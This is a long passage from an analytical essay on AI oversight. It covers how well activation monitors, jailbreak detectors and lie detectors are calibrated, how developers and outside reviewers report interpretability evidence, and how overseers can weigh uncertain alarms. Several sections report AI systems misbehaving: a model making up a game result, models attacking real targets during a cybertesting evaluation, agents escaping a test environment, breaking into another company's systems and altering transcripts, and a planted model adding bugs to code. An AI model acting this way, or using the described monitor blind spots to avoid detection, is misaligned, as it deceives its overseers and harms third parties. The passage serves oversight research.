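Suppose 8% of harmless attempts score higher than every unsafe attempt, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe attempt. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags fewer than 8% of harmless attempts catches no unsafe attempts. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no overseer would use.

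The AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Gao had also designated this monitor secondary before the test. The main activation monitor, which reads only the last token of the request, caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting.

At the 10% setting, the main monitor caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). The false-alarm rate was 20.0% both for a monitor that used only the visible text and for one that combined text and activations. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so its average false-alarm rate should have been about 5%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%, so they evidently came from different populations.

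At this setting, the combined monitor caught the same cases as the text-only monitor, so the activations added nothing. Gao also points out that activations hold no information beyond the text the agent has read, so a monitor's success doesn't prove that it found an intention that a reader of that text couldn't detect.

Gao had planned for at least 40 cases with unsafe attempts and labels the result "support-insufficient" because there were only 38. The shortfall hardly affects the conclusion about low detection, since catching none of 38 gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 9% for the detection rate. A bigger limitation is that the test used only one agent, one type of attack and ten attempts per case. When Gao recomputed the results with one attempt per case, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 8.8% and 11.8%, though only 34 cases were left for measuring them.

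Gao also tested monitors on three other benchmarks. One uses the high-stakes requests from McKenzie and colleagues, one asks whether a model will refuse a request, and one, ST-WebAgentBench, asks whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. These are the results for monitors that combine text and activations:

| Benchmark | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% setting: false alarms, detection | 10% setting: false alarms, detection |
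|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

On the first two benchmarks, false alarms stayed below the target and the activations improved detection. At the 5% setting, detection rose from 37.7% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. Some of the remaining misses on high-stakes requests probably come from having too little calibration data. With 69 calibration cases, only the highest score qualifies as a 5% threshold, and on average it flags 1.4% of harmless requests.

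A monitor can give better alarms despite a lower AUROC. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse.

### Thresholds on real user traffic

Researchers often calibrate monitors on curated prompts, which can differ a lot from what users write. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how this difference affects detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

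One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. Its false-alarm rate on the real prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Dolly prompts score lower than real ones, so they produce a threshold that is too low. The size of the calibration set was not the cause, because equally small sets of real prompts gave MTK lower false-alarm rates.

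Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on real user prompts, which brought false alarms back close to 5% but reduced detection. These are their results for a linear probe, averaged over 12 families of jailbreaks:

| Language model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
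| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly threshold detected more partly because it flagged far more harmless prompts than intended. Pairing the 95.4% detection rate with a 5% false-alarm rate measured on Dolly would be misleading, because the monitor does not achieve both on real traffic.

Detection also varied widely between jailbreak families, which the averages don't show. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family but caught only 11% of its jailbreaks after recalibration, because their scores were bunched just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught them all, while raising false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6%. Of the 16 pairings of a language model with an activation- or gradient-based detector, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but detection below 20%. With a 1% false-alarm target,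 none of these detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average.

### When the model changes

A threshold can also fail when the developer updates the model, even if the requests stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts on one version of a model, set the threshold for 1% false alarms, and applied both unchanged to the next version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when they moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to one trained to follow instructions. The probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

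This happens because an update can move all the scores together. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their mean, which gives 1% false alarms. If an update raises every harmless and harmful score by 1.3, the AUROC does not change. But the threshold is now only 1.03 above the harmless mean, so 15% of harmless scores exceed it. In the real updates, the spread of the scores also changed. A model that accounted for both the mean and the spread predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% for a model that used the mean alone.

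Drift in the other direction is harder to notice because it produces fewer alarms. In one comparison, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC again barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) judges monitors by AUROC instead. It found that 111 of 216 combinations needed repair after an update. Realignment, which maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's, repaired all of them without new labels. By the same criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons needed repair. When they tried realignment anyway, one version of it left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. An AUROC check can therefore miss a false-alarm rate that is off target, and a repair that restores the AUROC may leave the threshold in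 the wrong place.

### Recalibration, abstention and results by group

After a model update, the simplest remedy is to run the saved harmless calibration prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in nine comparisons. The average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels. Detection then depends on how well the old probe separates the new model's activations. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the detection rate fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

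The stored prompts can also show when recalibration is necessary. Shire and Kim counted how many of them set off the alarm before and after an update, at many layers of each model. The count identified about 94% of the layers where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. A rule based on AUROC identified 2% of the affected layers.

Stored prompts cannot correct for a change in what users write, because they represent the old traffic. The overseer then needs recent prompts that someone has confirmed to be harmless. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over better between two collections of real user prompts than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for hidden triggers in language models and reports a similar pattern. When the type of task changed, the detector could still separate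 triggered prompts from ordinary ones, but it needed a different threshold. The paper recommends calibrating on representative traffic from where the detector will run.

A method should set no threshold when it has too few harmless cases. Gao's method set none for ST-WebAgentBench, which had 23 independent cases when a 10% false-alarm rate required 29. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, so its measured false-alarm rate is zero, and Gao warns against reporting this as a success. A conformal rule would have set a threshold from the same 23 cases, even for a 5% target. Its guarantee would have held on average, but there would have been a 31% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeded 5%.

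An acceptable overall rate can also hide a poor one for a particular group. On AgentDojo at the 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases but in 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. Every unsafe case that any of the main monitors caught at that setting also involved Slack, so the overall detection rate gave no evidence of protection elsewhere. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each family of attacks. This would also reveal trade-offs, since changes to MTK's stored examples that improved detection of one family often reduced detection of the others.

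*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* notes that calibrating separately within each class gives a guarantee for each class, and the same approach works for groups of users or tasks. Calibrating by group takes much more data. With four groups, certifying a 5% false-alarm rate for each group separately requires 59 harmless cases per group. For 95% confidence that all four rates are below 5%, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 86 per group, or 344 in total. Rare groups may never supply that many, leaving the monitor with no certified threshold for them even if it has one for traffic as a whole.

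## How developers and outside reviewers report interpretability evidence

Interpretability readings can also inform larger decisions, such as whether to release a new model. AI developers publish some of this evidence in system cards, where they describe how they tested a model, and in risk reports, where they argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers outside the company usually have to judge an interpretability claim from a few sentences in one of these documents.

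### Readings in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. About four of those pages describe readings of the model's activations. The aim was to learn about the model's intentions without relying on its written reasoning, which may leave things out. The work had four steps:

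1. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring flagged some transcripts as concerning.
2. An investigator based on Claude reviewed the transcripts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond what its behaviour showed.
3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour.
4. People reviewed the groups. Each pattern also has a rating on a five-point scale for how much the decoded state reveals about the model's motivations.

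Anthropic lists ten patterns. The table compares three of them with a finding from the behavioural tests in the same card:

| Finding | Tool | Comparison or check | Number for uncertainty | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model treated a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise | NLA | Much later, its written reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a test | None | "suggested" |
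| The model was aware that it had made up a test result | NLA | The session had no tools for running code | None | "indicated" |
| The model decided on a harmful action before reasoning about it | NLA | None given | None | "suggests" |
| The model grades bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude produced it | Grades on a ten-point scale | The same transcripts, attributed to another company's model | 95% interval | None |

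Anthropic draws the same conclusion from all ten patterns: they are consistent with earlier models, and none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

In the second example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone shows that the model made this up, because it had no way to run the game. The NLA's description adds the claim that the model was aware of the fabrication. A good control would be a session in which the model did run the game and reported the result in similar words. If the NLA's description called that report fabricated too, its description of the original session would be no evidence of awareness.

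The support conversation is harder to interpret. The NLA's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. But the conversation was synthetic and scored, because it came from Anthropic's automated tests. The model's activations may have represented the conversation as a possible test, or they may only have reflected the style of machine-written text. Running the NLA on equally long conversations with real users would show whether it produces such descriptions only for synthetic ones, but not which explanation is right.

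Anthropic reports that these descriptions appeared at several positions in the text. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an NLA can make many errors over a long conversation, and the publicly released NLAs for other models often produce false details.

The card omits the number of transcripts the investigator read, the number of findings the human reviewers rejected, and the ratings the patterns received. The share of rejected findings would have given at least a rough error rate. Because the transcripts had already been flagged as concerning, the findings can't show how common the patterns are in ordinary use. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, while most of the card's other tests used the final one.

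The behavioural results are much easier to assess. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model in its automated audit and reports 95% intervals for the scores. These intervals cover sampling noise, but not the possibility that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. That possibility is the main weakness of the behavioural tests and a good reason to read activations, but the activation evidence is reported without any stated error.

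The hedging is also inconsistent. The NLA's descriptions "indicated" that the model had invented the result in the detailed example, but the model "internally knows" this in the list of patterns. Someone who read only the list would take the model's awareness as established.

Anthropic has reported stronger checks elsewhere. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Agreement between methods rules out some errors, but not those the methods share.

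Such documents also report results from tools other than NLAs. The section on model internals in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". To accept a claim based on these features, a reader has to trust both the label and the gradient estimate.

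### Investigations of real incidents

Incidents are a harder test of reporting practice, because investigators have to explain something that has already happened. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, this count gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% for the rate under the same conditions.

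Explaining the behaviour is harder than counting it. In AISI's own investigation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation, analysed what the model did and wrote, and asked it about the limits of its task. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

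These results leave open what the model represented when it attacked. It may have represented the targets as real and ignored this, or it may have worked out that they were real only after someone asked. An interpretability reading could help decide between these explanations, but if an NLA wrongly reported that the model believed its targets were fake, the attack would look less serious than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same caution should apply when the evidence for such a belief comes from an NLA, as it does for two of the ten patterns in the Mythos 5.1 card.

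In another incident that July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that a search for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" found none of these words in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report.

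The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Activations would have been a useful second source of evidence, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Without a working copy of the model, nobody can recompute its activations from a saved transcript.

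Henry is probably too optimistic in concluding that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had read it. As he acknowledges, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents over long chains of reasoning. Preserving the model would have let investigators try these techniques, but they might not have given a reliable answer.

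### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

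Interpretability therefore cannot have been the main basis for METR's agreement. Evidence that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe comes from testing its capabilities. Activation readings are meant to reveal what the model is trying to do, and any reassurance METR took from them was not enough to rule out misalignment.

For the review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Public evidence may also understate what a company has done. Anthropic may have measured its NLAs' error rates without publishing them, so the system card is evidence of what the company reports but only weak evidence of what it knows.

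Outside reviewers can correct for this only as far as their access allows. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Still, a reviewer who sees only a written report can check whether the conclusions follow from the findings but cannot rerun an NLA on a control transcript.

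METR had more access in two other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented", but thought more analysis would help in some places. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but even with wider access it disagreed with Anthropic about what to conclude from the evidence, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

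### Words or numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR was reviewing in October and November, grades its main claims in words. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, which roughly means that the models do not have undetected harmful aims across most situations. Four supporting claims each draw on different evidence:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
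- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The processes used to train these particular models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Interpretability probably contributes to the "very unlikely" judgment through the alignment assessment, since the assessment in the Mythos 5.1 card includes the NLA findings. The wording doesn't show how much those findings contributed or how far the four lines of evidence overlap. The overlap determines whether together they justify "very unlikely".

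There is a good argument for using words rather than numbers here, because a probability is easiest to justify when someone can count similar cases, and nobody has a collection of advanced models whose hidden aims are known. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If Anthropic replaced "very unlikely" with 3%, readers might assume that the figure came from data. Similarly, reporting from a single NLA reading that the model was 90% likely to be aware of its fabrication would suggest that many such readings had been checked, when they may not have been.

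Readers can interpret the same word very differently. Suppose a developer calls 20 independent problems "unlikely", and five turn out to be real. A reader who took the word to mean a 10% chance expected two. At that rate, five or more would turn up only about 4% of the time, so the developer looks overconfident. A reader who took it to mean 30% expected six and sees nothing wrong. Nobody can show that the developer is badly calibrated unless it said in advance what range of probabilities the word covered. Cotra similarly complains that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

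Vague wording also makes it easier to move a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on the November 2026 card for the next model, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he asks what higher score on the biology tests would have changed the rating, since without an answer nobody can tell whether the tests could have changed it. The Mythos 5.1 card raises the same issue for interpretability, because Anthropic does not specify what NLA output would have counted as a significant concern.

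Anthropic did change one verbal rating in that card, moving the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment up from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are evidence from behaviour rather than from a reading of activations.

Developers could put numbers on their largest claims, such as a 3% risk of catastrophe, but this would do little to make the claims testable because there would never be enough comparable cases to check the figures. One audit, however, can produce hundreds of interpretability readings, and some lead to predictions that researchers can check. For example, whenever an NLA describes a result as fabricated, the auditor could state a probability that the transcript will confirm this, before anyone looks for the missing tool call. With enough such readings, researchers could calibrate the NLA as a detector of fabrication,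 but they would still need to hedge the claim that the model was aware of the fabrication.

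## Using an uncertain reading in an oversight decision

An overseer deciding how to act on a reading faces the same problem as a doctor whose patient tests positive for a rare disease. Doctors normally consider how common the disease is, how much the result changes the probability that the patient has it, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When an alarm warrants a review

The strength of a reading is its likelihood ratio: how often the reading occurs in harmful cases divided by how often it occurs in harmless ones. A monitor has one ratio for alarms and another for clear readings:

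- alarm: detection rate / false-alarm rate
- clear reading: (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The overseer starts from the base rate, expressed as odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm), and multiplies:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1% of the requests to an AI system are harmful, and that a monitor catches 64% of these but also flags 5% of harmless requests. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.64/0.05, or 12.8. An alarm therefore raises the odds from 1:99 to 12.8:99, which is a probability of about 11%. Counting 10,000 requests gives the same answer:

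| | Alarm | Clear reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Share that are harmful | 11.4% | 0.4% | 1% |

Gao measured the 64% detection rate on high-stakes requests. The 5% was only the ceiling on the false-alarm rate at that threshold. The measured rate was lower, so the example probably understates how much evidence an alarm provides.

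Whether 11% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Let C_false be the cost of a needless review and C_miss the extra cost of missing a harmful request instead of catching it. If the probability of harm is p, reviewing wastes (1 − p) × C_false on average, and not reviewing loses p × C_miss. Reviewing is the better choice when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless review, the cut-off for review is 1/21, or 4.8%. An alarm at 11% therefore justifies a review but not a verdict, because almost nine out of ten flagged requests are harmless.

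The rule assumes that a review always reveals the truth. If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful requests, a review would prevent only half the loss, and the cut-off would rise to 9.1%. The cost ratio of 20 is also invented. Gao lists review burden and losses from intervention among the things a claim about a monitor should specify, but measured neither.

### What a wrong false-alarm rate costs

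In Gao's agent tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave almost twice that. Suppose that the monitor in the example has a false-alarm rate of 19%, although its documentation promises 5%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then only 3.4, and the probability of harm after an alarm is 3.3%, which is below the cut-off. An overseer who trusts the documentation would continue to review every alarm. If a needless review costs 1 unit and a miss costs 20, the totals for 10,000 requests are:

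| Policy | Needless reviews | Missed harmful requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor and no reviews | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Review every alarm, 5% false alarms | 495 | 36 | 1,215 |
| Review every alarm, 19% false alarms | 1,881 | 36 | 2,601 |

In this example, the monitor cuts the total cost by more than a third when its documentation is accurate. If the documentation gives the wrong false-alarm rate, following the monitor is worse than having none. Reviewing alarms lowers the total cost only if the false-alarm rate is below about 13%.

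The overseer could notice the problem without any labels, because there would be 1,945 alarms instead of the expected 559. An increase in harmful requests could also cause such a rise, and reviewing a random sample of the alarms would show which explanation is right.

### Two alarms from related tools

Suppose a second tool with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, the odds of harm rise by another factor of 12.8, and the probability of harm goes from 11% to about 62%. If the second tool is a copy of the first, it was certain to raise an alarm too, so the probability stays at 11%.

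Most pairs of tools fall in between. The overseer needs the likelihood ratio of the second alarm among requests that the first tool has flagged. Suppose the second tool flags 64% of the harmful requests in that group, as it would if the errors were independent, but also flags 50% of the harmless ones instead of 5%. The ratio is then 0.64/0.50, or 1.28, and the second alarm raises the probability that the request is harmful only to 14%.

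Measuring this overlap takes a lot of data. If the first tool has a false-alarm rate of 5%, researchers would have to run both tools on about 2,000 harmless requests to collect 100 of its false alarms and see how many the second tool repeats.

Probes, SAE features and verbalizers are likely to share errors. They often read the same activations, so if the model mistakes a harmless message about emergency exit doors for a dangerous one, all three tools may describe the model correctly and still flag the message. They may also depend on the same language model for their training labels or descriptions. An activation oracle is almost a copy of the model it reads, as Torrielli and colleagues note, so it may confuse the same concepts.

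Using models to check another model from the same family creates a similar problem. Anthropic used other Claude models extensively as graders and monitors when it trained and tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its risk report concludes that these models are unlikely to have cooperated to hide misalignment, partly because researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random. Graders can also share a blind spot without cooperating, and reading random transcripts helps detect that too.

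The report also cites "several independent lines of evidence" that the training process reduced risk. One is that monitoring of the training data found nothing that would lead to the most concerning kinds of misalignment, and another is experience with earlier models. These two may not be fully independent, because a type of misalignment that the monitoring can't detect could also have gone unnoticed in the earlier models.

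### What a clear reading rules out

In the example, a clear reading lowers the probability of harm from 1% to 0.4%. This sounds reassuring mainly because harm was already unlikely. The reading's likelihood ratio is 0.38, and by a common rule of thumb in medicine, a negative result is strong evidence only if its ratio is below 0.1.

The calculation also uses an average detection rate for all harmful requests, but an overseer may be worried about one kind of case, such as a model that lies about its goals. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. For three detectors that use activations or word probabilities, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones.

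If such a detector had a false-alarm rate of 5%, its balanced accuracy would determine its detection rate. The table shows what its readings would then mean for a base rate of 1%:

| Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (best on prompted lies) | 75% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 0.65 (best on trained lies) | 35% | 7% | 0.7% |
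| 0.50 (worst on trained lies) | 5% | 1% | 1% |

An overseer who used the first row when the last one applied would lower their risk estimate by almost three quarters because of a clear reading that was worthless as evidence.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they can be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they can support claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that the strong hope is far from achievable. The arithmetic supports this conclusion when the goal is plausible to begin with. If the probability that the model believes it has the goal starts at 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a negative reading justifies 95% confidence only if the detector catches at least 95% of models that hold the belief.

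Researchers estimate miss rates by planting lies or hidden goals in models and counting how many a tool misses. These estimates are imprecise when there are few tests. Anthropic has tested its auditing process, which includes more than interpretability, on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. The process succeeded in the first three, although in one of these an automated auditor found only seven of ten planted quirks. In the fourth, the audit missed a model that added bugs to code only after working in several sessions with the same memory file, though other monitoring detected the behaviour. If the exercises were a random sample, three successes in four would give a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the detection rate. Even 20 successes in 20 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%.

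Planted cases may also differ from the cases people worry about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. It compares some test models to a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no intention of misleading anyone. Whether a detector flags this model may therefore not show whether it can catch real deception.

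Cooney and colleagues addressed this by training models that reveal a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but claims not to know the user's gender. This contradiction is good evidence of a lie, but relying on it restricts the test to lies that researchers can detect in at least one way. A model that also kept its belief out of its reasoning would not have qualified as a test case. The miss rate on planted lies is therefore likely to be lower than the miss rate on the best-hidden lies.

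METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6 concerned the alignment assessment. METR thought the assessment might miss problems, because the model could recognise tests and because the assessment had already missed some minor misbehaviour. METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without this, nobody can work out how much a clean assessment should lower the probability of those goals.

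### When another test is worth buying

An overseer who is unsure after an alarm can run another test. The test is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision.

Suppose the overseer runs a second, independent test with the same error rates before each of the 559 reviews in the first example. If the second test also raises an alarm, the overseer carries out the review. If it raises no alarm, the probability that the request is harmful falls from 11% to 4.7%, just below the cut-off, and the overseer can skip the review. Over the 559 alarms, this avoids 470 needless reviews but lets through 23 harmful requests, whose harm is equivalent to 461 needless reviews. The net saving is about nine reviews, so the second test is worth running only if it uses less than 2% of the resources of a review.

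The same test is much more valuable when the response can do more harm. Suppose there is no time for a review, so the overseer must block or allow each request immediately, and blocking a harmless request causes a loss of 10 units. The cut-off is then 10/30, or 33%. One alarm is not enough to justify blocking, but two independent alarms are. With the second test, the overseer would stop 41 harmful requests and wrongly block 25 harmless ones. The net benefit is about one unit per alarm, 60 times as much as before.

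Running the second test on requests that the first tool cleared would not change the decision about whether to review them, because even an alarm would raise the probability only to 4.7%.

These values assume independent errors, but the second test that is easiest to add may be the least independent. Gao found that recording activations from one layer added no measurable delay to a single request, so running a second probe on the same activations takes very little extra time. However, that probe is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Evidence of a different kind, such as an investigation by people, takes more time and effort but may give the overseer more information.

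### Ranges and graded responses

Often nobody can defend a single number for the base rate. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, the probability after an alarm in the example is between 1.3% and 28%. A review is worthwhile whenever the base rate is above 0.4%, so the overseer only needs to decide whether it is above that threshold, which may be easier to agree on than an exact figure.

Error rates can be uncertain too. Gao's measured false-alarm rate of 0.7% corresponds to two false alarms in about 300 harmless requests. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.1% to 2.4%, which puts the probability after an alarm between 21% and 89%. Every value in this range justifies a review, so the uncertainty doesn't affect that decision, but it does affect one with a cut-off of 33%.

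An auditor can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is less reassuring but easier to support.

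Responses can be graded as well. Suppose that an audit tool with the error rates from the first example gives a reading about a model awaiting release, that 1% of such models are dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous one costs 200 units:

| Response | Cost if needless | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by experts | 1 | 0.5% |
| Delayed release | 10 | 4.8% |
| Cancelled release | 100 | 33% |

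The base rate alone justifies an investigation. One alarm raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 11%, which also justifies a delay. Cancelling would require something like a second independent alarm, which would raise the probability to 62%. A clear reading lowers it to 0.4%, but this makes the investigation unnecessary only if the tool catches more than 53% of dangerous models. Planted cases can't establish that for the best-hidden goals, so the overseer should investigate even after a clear reading.

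Each cut-off marks the point where one response becomes better than doing nothing. A delay has greater drawbacks than an investigation, so it is justified only if it prevents harm that an investigation alone would not, for example by giving the experts time to finish their work.

### Objections to numerical confidence

Critics can object that such calculations are falsely precise because several of the inputs are guesses. Work by Barrett and colleagues gives this objection some force. They studied a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold, and needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They also worked through an example in which three of the claims had confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these gives 43% if the claims are independent. Even if they are not, subtracting the total doubt (40% + 10% + 20%) from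 100% gives a lower bound of 30%. When the researchers included the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claims, the lower bound fell to zero.

Some researchers conclude that credible numbers are hard to produce but that trying to produce them improves the safety case, because it reveals which doubts matter most. Someone who releases a model without these numbers is still acting as if the probability of danger were below some cut-off. If a single number would be falsely precise, reporting a range is better than reporting nothing, as long as the overseer checks whether different values in the range would lead to different decisions.

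Numbers can also make a tool seem more reliable than it is. The developers of one deception probe reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set its threshold, and after they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%. If 1% of answers are deceptive, the correction lowers the probability of deception after an alarm only from 49% to 42%. But it raises the probability of deception after a clear reading from 0.04% to 0.27%, almost seven times as high. The error could be found because the developers published the number with its code. It would have been much harder to find if they had published only a verbal rating such as "reliable".

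Forensic science offers a partial remedy for misplaced authority. Many forensic experts report only a likelihood ratio, such as how much more probable a DNA match is if the suspect left the sample than if someone else did, and leave the other evidence to the court. On a verbal scale common in European laboratories, a ratio between 10 and 100 counts as "moderate support", which would describe the alarm in the example. An interpretability report could also give only the likelihood ratio and let the overseer supply the base rate.

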